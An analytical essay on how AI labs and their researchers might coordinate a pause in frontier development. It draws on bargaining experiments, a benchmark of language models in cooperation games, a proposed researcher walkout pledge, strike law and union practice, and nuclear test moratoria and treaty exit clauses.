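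In *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, Karagözoğlu and Kocher (2019) compared bargaining under different degrees of time pressure. First proposals, concessions and settlement terms were very similar across these conditions. But under greater pressure, more talks failed, especially when the two sides' first proposals conflicted sharply, and bargainers were less likely to agree on an equal split.

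Among the pairs that did agree, a larger share settled at the last moment when the deadline was short. That effect disappeared when Karagözoğlu and Kocher included the pairs that failed to agree. To illustrate, suppose 100 pairs bargain under a long deadline and 100 under a short one, and 20 in each group settle at the last moment. If 5 pairs fail under the long deadline and 20 fail under the short one, last-moment deals make up 21 per cent of agreements under the long deadline (20 of 95) and 25 per cent under the short one (20 of 80), but 20 per cent of all pairs in both groups. The share of agreements is higher under the short deadline only because fewer pairs settle earlier.

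Many signatures on the final day are weak evidence that a signing deadline worked, because they leave out any agreements the deadline prevented. A short deadline is particularly risky if labs start far apart on the terms of a pause. Companies take longer than experimental subjects to approve an offer, which adds to the risk, but they can often reopen talks after a deadline passes.

### Language models as players

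Researchers have also begun to use AI models as players in these games. *GT-HarmBench* tested 15 language models on 1,535 written scenarios, each with two players and two possible actions. On average, the models chose the action that was best for both players together 61 per cent of the time. They did so in 47 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas and 57 per cent of stag hunts.

The averages combine very different results. In prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98 per cent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 per cent. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 59 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas but only 31 per cent of stag hunts, even though cooperation is easier in a stag hunt. In one scenario, a defence minister had to choose between accepting verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment, while a rival state faced the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the limits, while Grok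 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment.

The researchers also added mechanisms such as communication and commitment devices to the games. These mechanisms improved outcomes by up to 31 per cent, and mediation helped most.

These results are evidence only about the 15 models tested, and they date quickly. The providers of Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro withdrew those models before the researchers could repeat the tests. All 15 models chose between two actions in a written story and had no money to lose, so their answers don't show how the companies that built them would behave. The results matter more directly if negotiators use such models for advice, because two labs that consulted different models about the same pledge could get opposite recommendations.

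## Labour disputes, and a proposed walkout by AI researchers

Workers who vote to strike make a conditional threat that puts their own wages at risk, whereas the students in the experiments risked a few euros. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, proposed a similar threat by AI researchers, in which staff at the frontier labs would promise to stop work together if enough of their colleagues promised the same.

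### The walkout pledge

Each signatory would agree to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees of each frontier lab signed. The author left both numbers open. Signatories could take holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work but refuse to do anything except safety research. The aim was to slow the race temporarily and draw public and government attention. The moratorium on mirror life, a line of research that synthetic biologists had agreed to halt, inspired the proposal.

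Researchers would sign with their real names and prove where they worked. The organisers would keep the names secret and publish them only if every lab reached N. Until then, a website would show the number of signatories at each lab under labels such as "Org. A". Outsiders could see how many researchers were willing to make a personal sacrifice, and signatories could see when a walkout was close. The provisional list of labs was OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signatories could withdraw if their circumstances changed, and would be expected to if they left the lab where they had signed.

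The author admitted having no real solution to several problems. One is how to confirm that a signatory works at a lab without alerting the employer, since even checking a work email address carries some risk. Signatories could also lose their jobs, and some could not afford months without pay. Many researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, and those on H-1B work visas have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job. If K were three months, a dismissed visa holder might have to leave the country before the walkout ended. Researchers in China could face government scrutiny, and the author did not know whether Western staff would take part without them.

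In October, three safety researchers announced that OpenAI had fired them and accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, said managers told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI cited a "significant breach of trust" and denied that it had fired them for raising safety concerns, The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reported. Whichever account is right, the firings give their colleagues more reason to fear retaliation if they put their names on a walkout website.

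One reader of the proposal objected that AI progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, in which case a walkout would slow it very little. The author replied that labs still need their researchers, but conceded that time may be running out for a walkout to have a major effect.

### How one lab can block the walkout

No one walks out unless every lab reaches N, so the walkout depends on the lab with the fewest willing staff. Suppose each of the seven labs has the same chance of reaching N, independently of the others. The table compares the proposed rule with a looser one that requires only five labs to reach N.

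| Chance that each lab reaches N | All seven reach it | At least five reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 23% |
| 80% | 21% | 85% |
| 90% | 48% | 97% |

Some labs are much less likely to reach N than others. If the five Western labs each had a 90 per cent chance and the two Chinese labs had 20 per cent each, a walkout would happen about 2 per cent of the time. Dropping the Chinese labs from the list would raise that to 59 per cent, but Alibaba and DeepSeek could then keep working while their rivals slowed down. Because the tallies are anonymous, signatories cannot see which lab is blocking the walkout and don't know where to look for more support.

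A fixed N would also disrupt small labs proportionally more than large ones. If N were 50, a walkout could remove half the researchers from a lab with 100 but only 2.5 per cent from a lab with 2,000. A percentage would spread the disruption more evenly, though the organisers would have to decide which employees count as researchers.

The right to revoke makes the count unstable near the threshold. If N is 100 and each of the seven labs has exactly 100 signatories, one person who changes jobs can cancel the walkout for the other 699. Suppose each signatory has a 5 per cent chance of revoking during the notice period before the walkout. With 105 signatories at each lab, the chance that all seven labs still have at least 100 at the end is about 2 per cent. With 110 at each lab, it is 86 per cent. The organisers should therefore wait for a margin above N before announcing a date.

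Revocations may also become more common as the number of signatures rises, because signing commits nobody to anything until a walkout looks likely. When the donors in San Diego could only pledge or refuse, 47 per cent of those who pledged later declined to give. At that rate, 189 researchers at a lab would have to sign for 100 to follow through. But a $5 donation is a poor guide to how people treat their careers, so the real figure could be much higher or lower.

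One remedy would be a confirmation round, in which signatories would have a week to confirm or revoke once every lab had reached N. The organisers would then count again before closing the list and publishing the names. Publication would discourage people from backing out, because their employers would already know they had signed and they would be letting down colleagues who had taken the same risk. But a company could sabotage the walkout by asking loyal employees to sign and confirm, waiting for the organisers to publish the names, and then keeping those employees at work.

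### How unions organise a strike

Unions have dealt with many of these problems by putting several steps between a threat to stop work and the stoppage.

| Feature of a strike | What it does | Nearest equivalent in the walkout pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation vote | Lets union leaders call a strike without obliging them to | The public tally |
| Strike deadline | Gives the employer a date by which to settle | None |
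| Strike fund | Replaces part of the strikers' lost wages | None |
| Cooling-off period | Delays a strike to leave time for mediation | Any notice given before the walkout |
| No-strike clause | Rules out strikes while a contract lasts, usually in return for arbitration of disputes | None |

A strike authorisation vote lets a union's leaders call a strike or drop the threat. On 2 September 2026, about 14,000 security officers who guard the California offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and other technology companies authorised a strike, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). They work for contractors such as Allied Universal, and their union could call off the strike if it were offered enough. Nobody can call off the walkout under the researchers' pledge. Once each lab reaches N, every signatory has promised to stop work, even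 if the labs agreed to a pause the day before.

The pledge also lacks a strike deadline, so its count can stay just below N for years without putting any particular pressure on an employer. By contrast, a union that lets its deadline pass without a deal or a walkout makes its next threat less believable.

Strike funds limit how long members can hold out. The United Auto Workers had about $825 million in its fund at the start of its 2023 dispute with Ford, General Motors and Stellantis, and strike pay was $500 a week. If all 146,000 members at the three companies had stopped work at once, the money would have lasted about 11 weeks. The union instead began with three plants and added more as talks went on, which made the fund last longer and let the union threaten further walkouts. A fund paying 700 AI researchers $20,000 a month each would need $42 million for a three-month walkout. A large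 foundation could afford that, and it would help signatories with few savings, but it would not solve visa problems.

The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 lets the US president ask a court to suspend a strike for an 80-day cooling-off period if the strike would endanger national health or safety. Delaying a walkout by AI researchers in this way would give rival labs time to negotiate, but it would also give employers time to find out who had signed.

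Most contract disputes never reach a strike. In *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining*, Cramton and Tracy (1992) examined negotiations over large US labour contracts between 1970 and 1989. About 10 per cent led to strikes. In about 47 per cent, the union held out, meaning its members kept working under the old terms after the contract expired while talks continued.

Cramton and Tracy explained these disputes by the union's uncertainty about how much the firm can afford to pay. A firm that could afford higher wages has an incentive to claim that it can't. But a more profitable firm loses more during a dispute, so it tends to settle early, and a firm that takes longer to settle shows that it can afford less. The union chooses between a strike, which puts more pressure on the firm but costs workers their wages, and a holdout, in which they keep working at the old wage. Strikes were more common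 when inflation had eroded that wage or when unemployment had fallen. Frontier AI researchers resemble workers in a tight labour market, since they can easily find other jobs. But they are so well paid that they would lose a lot of money by stopping work, which favours staying and objecting from inside.

Strikes also depend on how easily the employer can replace the strikers. Cramton, Gunderson and Tracy (1999), in *The Effect of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Strikes and Wages*, compared private-sector negotiations under different Canadian labour laws between 1967 and 1993. Bans on replacement workers were associated with more frequent and longer strikes and with higher wages, which more than made up for the pay workers lost while on strike. Laws that required conciliation before a strike did little to reduce the cost of disputes. Provisions for reopening a contract before it expired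 appeared to benefit both sides, which fits the earlier argument that parties to a long pause need some way to revise its terms.

### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

The closest precedent for a walkout at a frontier lab took place at OpenAI, over the dismissal of its chief executive rather than any proposal to slow AI development. The board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Monday, more than 500 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign, and the number soon passed 700. They demanded that the whole board step down and that Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, return.

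Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, made the threat believable. It had announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there, and the signatories wrote that it had assured them of jobs for every OpenAI employee. The employees would therefore have lost little by leaving, and OpenAI could hardly have operated without them. Late on the Tuesday, four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return under a new board. The staff got most of what they had asked for without having to carry out the threat, though one of the old directors, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat.

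The OpenAI employees who signed the letter could easily have backed out, since they wrote only that they "may choose to resign" and had deposited no money and signed no contract. The letter still succeeded because so many people signed, all of them had somewhere else to work, and the board could meet their main demand with a single decision. They also had a financial reason to sign, as OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, which would have fallen through if the company collapsed. Staff who threatened to leave over a pause would instead be putting the value of their shares at risk.

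### What an employer can concede

A strike works because the employer can end it by meeting the strikers' demands. A lab whose staff strike for a pause can stop its own training runs but not its rivals'.

In the three-lab example, a lab does 2 units better by continuing than by pausing, whatever the others do. A strike that cost the lab 3 units if it continued development would therefore lead it to pause. If only A's staff went on strike, A would pause alone and get −2, while B and C got 4 each. If staff at all three labs went on strike, all three would pause and each would get 6. This is a good reason for the pledge to require signatories from every lab.

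But the strike has this effect only if it ends when the employer pauses. Under the LessWrong proposal, signatories stay away for K months regardless, so a lab gains nothing by pausing. The walkout would slow research while it lasted, to the extent that the labs depended on the people who had left. To win a longer pause, the signatories would need a demand that their own employer could meet. For example, they could stay out until their employer signed a pledge to pause if the other labs did, which it could do without waiting for its rivals.

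The blogger Scott Alexander described a narrower arrangement in *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* (2026). Suppose OpenAI tells its researchers to adopt a model design that makes the model's reasoning harder to monitor, arguing that Anthropic will otherwise do so first. Organised staff at OpenAI could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if Anthropic adopted the design. If so, both groups can refuse, and neither company has to fear that the other will get ahead. Each employer can meet this demand by keeping its current design. Alexander acknowledged that Meta or DeepSeek could still build the new one, and that such an agreement might be on the border of legality.

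### What US law protects

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together over their pay or working conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court found that a company had broken the law by firing seven workers who walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop. Alexander therefore expected that an informal group of AI researchers would be protected without a recognised union. The Act doesn't cover supervisors, so senior researchers who direct other people's work may have no protection. It also doesn't protect staff in London or Hangzhou.

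An employer may not fire workers for a protected strike, but it may hire permanent replacements for those striking for better terms, who then have to wait for a vacancy to return. Workers who strike in protest against the employer's violations of labour law are entitled to their jobs back when the strike ends. The security guards authorised a strike of this second type, which gives them a stronger legal position if the violations are proved.

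The Act might not protect a walkout meant to slow the whole industry, because that goal is only weakly connected to the strikers' own jobs. Alexander suggested choosing demands that concern both safety and working conditions, such as protection for whistleblowers, staffing of safety teams, or limits on automating AI research, which threatens researchers' jobs. Employees can strike over other matters, but the company may then fire them. He thought companies would seldom fire a large group, because top researchers are nearly irreplaceable and mass dismissals would make national news. Being hard to replace protects a few individuals less, as the firing of three people at OpenAI shows.

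Partial refusals to work are riskier for employees than full walkouts. The National Labor Relations Board and the courts have generally denied protection to employees who stay at work and collect their pay but refuse some assigned tasks or deliberately work slowly. A signatory who took the mildest option in the LessWrong proposal, coming to work but doing only safety research, could therefore be easier to dismiss than one who stayed at home, unless the employer had agreed to the change.

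Under section 502 of the Taft-Hartley Act, employees who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" at their place of employment are not on strike, so a no-strike clause doesn't bind them. In *Gateway Coal v. United Mine Workers* (1974), the Supreme Court required objective evidence of the danger, not just an honest fear. Workplace safety rules also protect employees who refuse a task that puts them in immediate danger of death or serious injury, if there is no time to get the hazard corrected in the usual way. These rules were written for hazards such as bad air in a mine. An AI researcher who expects a new model to endanger the whole world would struggle to show a danger specific to the office.

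### What lab staff have done since the proposal

The proposed walkout pledge had no organiser because its author was unable to lead it. The largest joint action by lab staff since then, the July statement *Pacing the Frontier*, was a request to the US government. It did not commit its signatories to anything and, as The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, did not call for a pause or a stop.

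The statement shows that employees of rival labs can act together publicly, under their own names. But they had little to fear from their employers. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic endorsed it as a company, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories also disagreed about what they wanted. The Decoder reported that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberately pacing AI could do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response, while Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity had to slow the race to survive. The 1,171 signatures are therefore poor evidence of how many people would walk out.

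Some employees have gone further on their own by leaving their companies. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic, resigned in September before he had worked there long enough for his stock options to vest, as Kim noted in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*. His posts accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" drew more than 100 million views. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and announced that he was joining METR.

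Coxon's resignation encouraged others to organise. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), based on interviews with a dozen employees at several companies, described staff urging executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. It also described a new group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. Campaign groups addressed their call for a national walkout on 20 October to the general public, and the demand on Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* page was an AI freeze.

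By late November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem could be solved, others wanted to keep such models inside the companies, and others wanted their companies to stop training new models altogether. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic replied that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Amodei later confirmed some of the reporting and acknowledged that Anthropic had pushed back its releases, according to Ya Libnan. The sources were anonymous and Mills gave no count of those who wanted training to stop, so the report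 establishes that some employees hold this view but not that any lab is close to an N.

Staff who share these fears disagree about whether to resign at once or stay and organise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argued that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should normally stop, and should tell others to stop too. SURA, the strategy Alexander had criticised, stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". A researcher can resign immediately without anyone else's signature, but can no longer strike after leaving. If the most worried researchers leave first, it also becomes harder for their lab to reach N.

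### Shares that lose value in a pause

Many lab employees have a financial reason to oppose a pause, because part of their pay is in shares whose value depends on future growth. Suppose a researcher earns $400,000 a year in cash and holds $3 million in shares. If a pause cut the share price by a quarter, the researcher would lose $750,000, or almost two years' cash pay. The fall would probably be smaller if rivals paused too, since the company would keep its place in the market. Employees who want a pause therefore have a reason to prefer one that is conditional on rivals pausing.

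Researchers who are angry about a pause could put pressure on management, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, or move to a lab that is still training models, which would speed up a rival. Executives who expect this have a reason never to start a pause. Fear of losing staff can also work in favour of safety. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argued that public criticism influences AI companies partly because they worry that their staff will decide they are on the wrong side and leave.

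Paying employees mainly in cash, or in some other form that keeps its value if capabilities work stops, would weaken their incentive to resist a pause. A company could also offer to buy back the shares its staff already hold before a pause begins. The hypothetical researcher would then have nothing to gain from an early restart. But buying out 500 such people would cost $1.5 billion, which a company would find hardest to afford when it was giving up future sales. It would have to buy the shares early, before anyone expected a pause to lower their price.

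A lab could also warn staff well before a pause, give each researcher a second role to take up if one begins, or offer long paid leave. Employees who run servers or prepare data could mostly carry on, so only a fairly small group of researchers would need new projects. Safety research is the obvious place for them, but a lab with a tiny safety team would struggle to absorb hundreds of newcomers in a few weeks.

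Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, included a similar measure in his plan for a lab that pauses first. The company would move its capabilities staff to safety research and product work instead of firing them, and would resume training if others did not follow. Product work would bring in some revenue and support the share price, and the right to resume would limit how long employees bore the cost of pausing alone.

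## Earlier moratoria, and treaties with exit clauses

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 and did not resume for almost three years. Each had announced its own pledge, with its own conditions and terms for withdrawing, and they had signed no joint agreement. This makes the moratorium the closest historical match to several AI labs each promising to pause if the others do.

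### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The Soviet Union made the opening offer to stop nuclear tests in March 1958, when it had just finished a series and the United States was about to begin one. Eisenhower (1958), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, complained that the Soviets made the promise not to test in "bold headlines" but reserved the right in "small type" to test if the Americans did. The United States went ahead with its series. A lab that has just finished training a model could similarly offer to stop training new ones while giving up little.

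That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a network of monitoring stations could police a ban. On 22 August, Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958) offered to stop US tests for a year from the start of treaty talks, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. He also proposed that the treaty itself be renewed year by year, provided that inspections were working and wider arms control was progressing. The Soviet reply, which the United Nations circulated, proposed limiting the talks to two or three weeks, but they lasted more than three years.

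The talks opened on 31 October, and the United States stopped testing that day with a series unfinished. The Soviet Union exploded devices on 1 and 3 November, according to *Statement by the Prime Minister* (Menzies, 1961), a Western chronology by Australia's leader. Eisenhower's condition had failed within a day. On 7 November, *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (Eisenhower, 1958) declared that the Soviet tests had released the United States from its offer, but that it would hold off testing "for the time being". The Soviet Union then stopped too. If the American pledge had lapsed automatically when its condition failed, the moratorium would have ended in its first week.

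Over the following year the three governments changed their pledges separately. By the end of August 1959 they stood as follows.

| Country | Promise | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No tests until 31 December 1959, extended from 31 October | The date |
| Britain | No tests while the Geneva talks remained useful | Britain's judgement that they no longer were |
| Soviet Union | No tests | Tests by "the Western Powers" |

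The Soviet wording comes from *Atom Tests* (1959), a report in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press* that quoted the Soviet government's statement. The government added that it would be free from its pledge only if the West resumed testing.

As the American date approached, officials argued over what should follow. Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate* reported that New York's governor, Nelson Rockefeller, called for new tests. John McCone, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to extend the halt only from week to week, according to Papers Past's *U.S. A-Test Ban* (1959). The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting* (1959) records that Secretary of State Christian Herter suggested at a December meeting that they keep that plan private and tell the public only that the United States had no present intention of testing.

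Vice President Richard Nixon doubted that a week-to-week halt would stay temporary. He pointed out that Eisenhower was about to return from a foreign tour as a "prince of peace" and could hardly order tests within 60 days unless the Soviets did something outrageous. Another adviser, Gordon Gray, asked whether the United States was drifting into an "uncontrolled moratorium". He thought that if the country was in practice never going to resume testing, it might do better to accept the best inspection system it could get, even a weak one.

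On 29 December, Eisenhower (1959) announced in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the American pledge not to test nuclear weapons would expire two days later. The United States considered itself free to resume testing but would announce any resumption in advance, with no minimum notice period. Neither side tested from January 1960, but the Americans had now promised only to give a warning, while the Soviet promise still depended on what the West did.

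### The French tests and the Soviet resumption

France had made no pledge. It exploded its first atomic bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and had tested four by the end of April 1961. The Soviet pledge did not specify whether France counted as one of the Western powers, so it was unclear whether the first French test had freed the Soviet Union to test.

On 15 May 1961 the Soviet Union warned that it would resume nuclear testing if France continued to test. Soviet radio announced the decision to resume on the evening of 30 August, Washington time. The United States had learned of it only slightly earlier, through intelligence, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Charles Stelle, the American delegate in Geneva, pointed out that France had not tested again when Soviet tests began on 1 September, according to a chronology in an archive kept by ICAAD, a human rights organisation.

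*Letter from the Permanent Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (Zorin, 1961) delivered the Soviet government's explanation to the UN as an attachment. The government blamed Western military preparations and the dispute over Germany, and argued that the French tests put the Soviet Union at a disadvantage to NATO. It asked how the United States and Britain would react if Czechoslovakia, a Soviet ally, were testing hydrogen bombs while everyone else abstained. It also claimed that the Americans were about to resume underground tests and wanted only a pretext.

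A week later Khrushchev gave the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, further reasons. According to the Soviet record in the Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India* (1961), he described Western inspection plans as espionage and claimed that the Soviet Union had carried out fewer tests than the Western countries. He added that a test ban would lull the public while both sides went on making bombs.

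It is hard to tell how much France mattered to the decision. President Kennedy said the Soviets had prepared in secret for many months, which suggests they started while the pledge was in force. Two years later the Soviet government signed a test ban that France did not join, although that treaty was easier to accept because it still allowed underground testing.

### What the loose terms bought and cost

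The three countries' halt began ten weeks after Eisenhower's offer and lasted 34 months. If they had waited for an inspection treaty, the halt would not have begun in that time, because they never agreed on one. Menzies reported that by December 1960 the negotiators had adopted a preamble and 17 articles of a draft treaty. In 1961 the West lowered the number of yearly inspections it wanted in each nuclear country from 20 to as few as 12.

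The vagueness left officials unsure what counted as a test. In the December 1959 meeting, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates asked whether any release of nuclear energy amounted to a weapons test. His department wanted experiments to check that bombs could not go off by accident, while McCone feared that newspapers would report them as a resumption of testing. Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, later carried out a few dozen such experiments in secret during the moratorium, each releasing less nuclear energy than a pound of TNT. AI labs could similarly disagree about whether a small training run for safety research breaks a pause.

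The two sides also differed in how quickly they could restart. The Soviet Union carried out more than 40 tests in about two months, according to Kennedy's speech *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (The White House, 1962). The United States set off a small underground explosion on 15 September but did not begin its own atmospheric series until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviets. Kennedy explained that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never happen, or keep large laboratories on standby until another country broke its word. A country can become slow to restart without intending to, as the United States did, and in Gan's model of an AI pause, a slow leader shortens the time a pause can hold.

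Kennedy concluded that the United States should never again offer "an uninspected moratorium". But he was defending a decision to test, and he conceded that the Soviet test series had not by itself given the Soviet Union nuclear superiority. Most of the damage he described might come from a further Soviet series if the West made no progress in the meantime.

The United States was also less free to leave in practice than its formal right suggested. Nixon and Gray expected public opinion to stop the president from using that right, and feared that this would weaken the American position in the talks over inspection. The Soviet government had less to fear from its own public. Leaving can thus be much harder for one party than for another with the same right, and the party that can leave more easily can prepare its exit while the other feels bound.

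### A narrower promise that lasted

After the Soviet nuclear tests began, Kennedy and Macmillan (1961), in *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan Proposing a Three-Power Agreement*, offered to ban tests in the atmosphere at once, without new inspections. The offer was open until 9 September, and Kennedy repeated this deadline when he ordered underground tests on 5 September. Khrushchev rejected the offer. Eisenhower had already proposed an atmosphere-only ban in April 1959, and his officials kept it as a fallback at the end of that year. McCone, in *Memorandum From McCone to the AEC General Manager*, recorded that the officials preferred a plan that would also have banned underground tests large enough for instruments to detect.

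The disagreement over a nuclear test ban was about what each side could verify from a distance. Open-air tests spread fallout that other countries can detect, but a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake. Firing the bomb in a large cavity, known as decoupling, muffles the shock further. On 2 July 1963, Khrushchev accepted a treaty that left out underground tests. *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in Retrospect* (Bechhoefer, 1973) notes that the governments then agreed on a text in 34 days, after years of deadlock over inspections.

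The Limited Test Ban Treaty needed ratification by all three original parties and took effect on 10 October 1963 (FCDO, 1964). It has no expiry date, but a member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980, but none of the three original parties left in response.

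This promise outlasted the moratorium partly because it still allowed underground tests. Most of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests have been underground, and most of those took place after 1963. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development. A pause on the largest AI training runs could have a similar weakness if labs could make most of the same progress using methods it still allowed.

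### A halt that the other side never joined

The Soviet Union tried another moratorium in 1985, this time alone. In April it told an American research group that it would stop testing on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*, in the Los Angeles Times, quoted the group's deputy director, a retired admiral, who called the wording "troublesome" because it was unclear whether the halt depended on the United States doing the same.

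In July 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear testing until the end of the year, whatever the United States did, and for longer if it joined. The United States didn't join, but he extended the halt anyway in January 1986. He declared it over after an American test that April, then revived it in May, following the Chernobyl disaster. In August he extended it to the end of the year. In December he announced that Soviet tests would resume after the first American test of 1987. The United States tested on 3 February and the Soviet Union on 26 February.

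The Reagan administration carried out more than 20 tests in those 18 months. It wanted to keep testing to maintain and modernise its weapons, and it pointed to the Soviet breakout of 1961 as a reason to distrust moratoria. Gorbachev's extensions also gave it little reason to hurry. Each date passed without a penalty, so American officials could reasonably expect another extension, and they benefited from Soviet restraint without stopping their own tests. This matches the case in the three-lab example where lab A pauses alone, hoping to shame B and C into joining, and gets −2 while they get 4 each.

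In 1986 Gorbachev let American scientists set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site, which earlier Soviet governments would have called spying. He gained from this because it made it easier to argue that both sides could monitor compliance with a test ban.

After the Cold War, countries matched one another's halts in nuclear testing. Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests again in October 1991, and a year later the US Congress imposed a nine-month halt. President Clinton extended it in 1993 on the understanding that no other country would test. China tested that October, but Clinton kept the halt in place, as Eisenhower had in November 1958. By 1996 the five main nuclear powers had all stopped testing.

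### Forty-four named states, or two-thirds of the market

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 was meant to turn those halts into a permanent ban on all nuclear explosions. It takes effect only once 44 named states have ratified it. They are the states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Nearly 180 countries have ratified the treaty, but it is still not in force because it lacks ratification from nine of the 44. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

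A treaty that needs all 44 states on a list to ratify it can easily fail to take effect, even if almost all of them are willing. If each had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all would do so is about 10 per cent. For even odds, each would need a chance above 98 per cent. In practice the decisions are linked, which can make matters worse, since Pakistan has reason to wait for India, and China has reason to wait for the United States. During the negotiations, India also refused to sign and then objected to a clause that still made the treaty depend on its signature.

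The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of those chemicals. It took effect on 1 January 1989, the earliest date its text allowed, with about 30 members that accounted for roughly four-fifths of consumption.

A state could block the protocol alone only if it accounted for more than a third of consumption. The protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so a holdout lost more as membership grew. In the three-lab example, this would be like lowering the 8 units that C gets by continuing while A and B pause.

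Ozone was also an easier problem. Chemical companies expected to sell substitutes, and the United States government judged that the health benefits far exceeded the cost. The original treaty required only a freeze followed by gradual cuts to half of 1986 levels, with a ten-year delay for developing countries, and members tightened it later. The CTBT required states that based their security on nuclear weapons to stop testing them completely and permanently. An entry-into-force rule like the ozone treaty's, which was based on share of consumption, might not have brought the CTBT into force any sooner, because a comparable rule for testing would have had to count the United States, Russia and China.

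The AI equivalent of the ozone formula would be for a pause to take effect once labs with a set share of the computing power used for frontier training had joined. The pause could then begin without the smallest labs, but any lab that owned more than the remaining share could still block it by staying out.

Even so, the CTBT's signatories have largely behaved as if it were in force. Since 1996, only India and Pakistan (in 1998) and North Korea (six times between 2006 and 2017) have announced nuclear tests, and none of them had signed the treaty. But without the missing ratifications, on-site inspections cannot begin, and each government's restraint rests on a policy that it can change.

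### Leaving with notice

The exit clause of 1963 became a model for later arms treaties, which mostly added a duty to explain.

| Treaty | Notice | Must the leaver state its reasons? | Who has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban (1963) | 3 months | No | Nobody |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation (1968) | 3 months | Yes, including to the UN Security Council | North Korea, disputed |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (1972) | 6 months | Yes | United States, 2002 |
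| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 1 year, after an initial 4 years | No | Nobody |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (1987) | 6 months | Yes | United States, 2019 |

In the arms treaties, each state decides for itself whether its supreme interests are at risk, without needing a court or panel to agree. The exit clause therefore rules out few withdrawals, but a state that uses it must say publicly that something extraordinary has happened, and the others have some months to respond.

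In March 1993, North Korea gave the required 90 days' notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. It suspended the notice after talks with the United States, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving at once, arguing that 89 of the 90 days had already run. Other members have never agreed on whether it left properly. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The notice period gave other countries time to bargain in 1993, as intended, but North Korea then counted those days toward its withdrawal in 2003. A pause pledge could prevent this by restarting the full period whenever a lab renews its notice.

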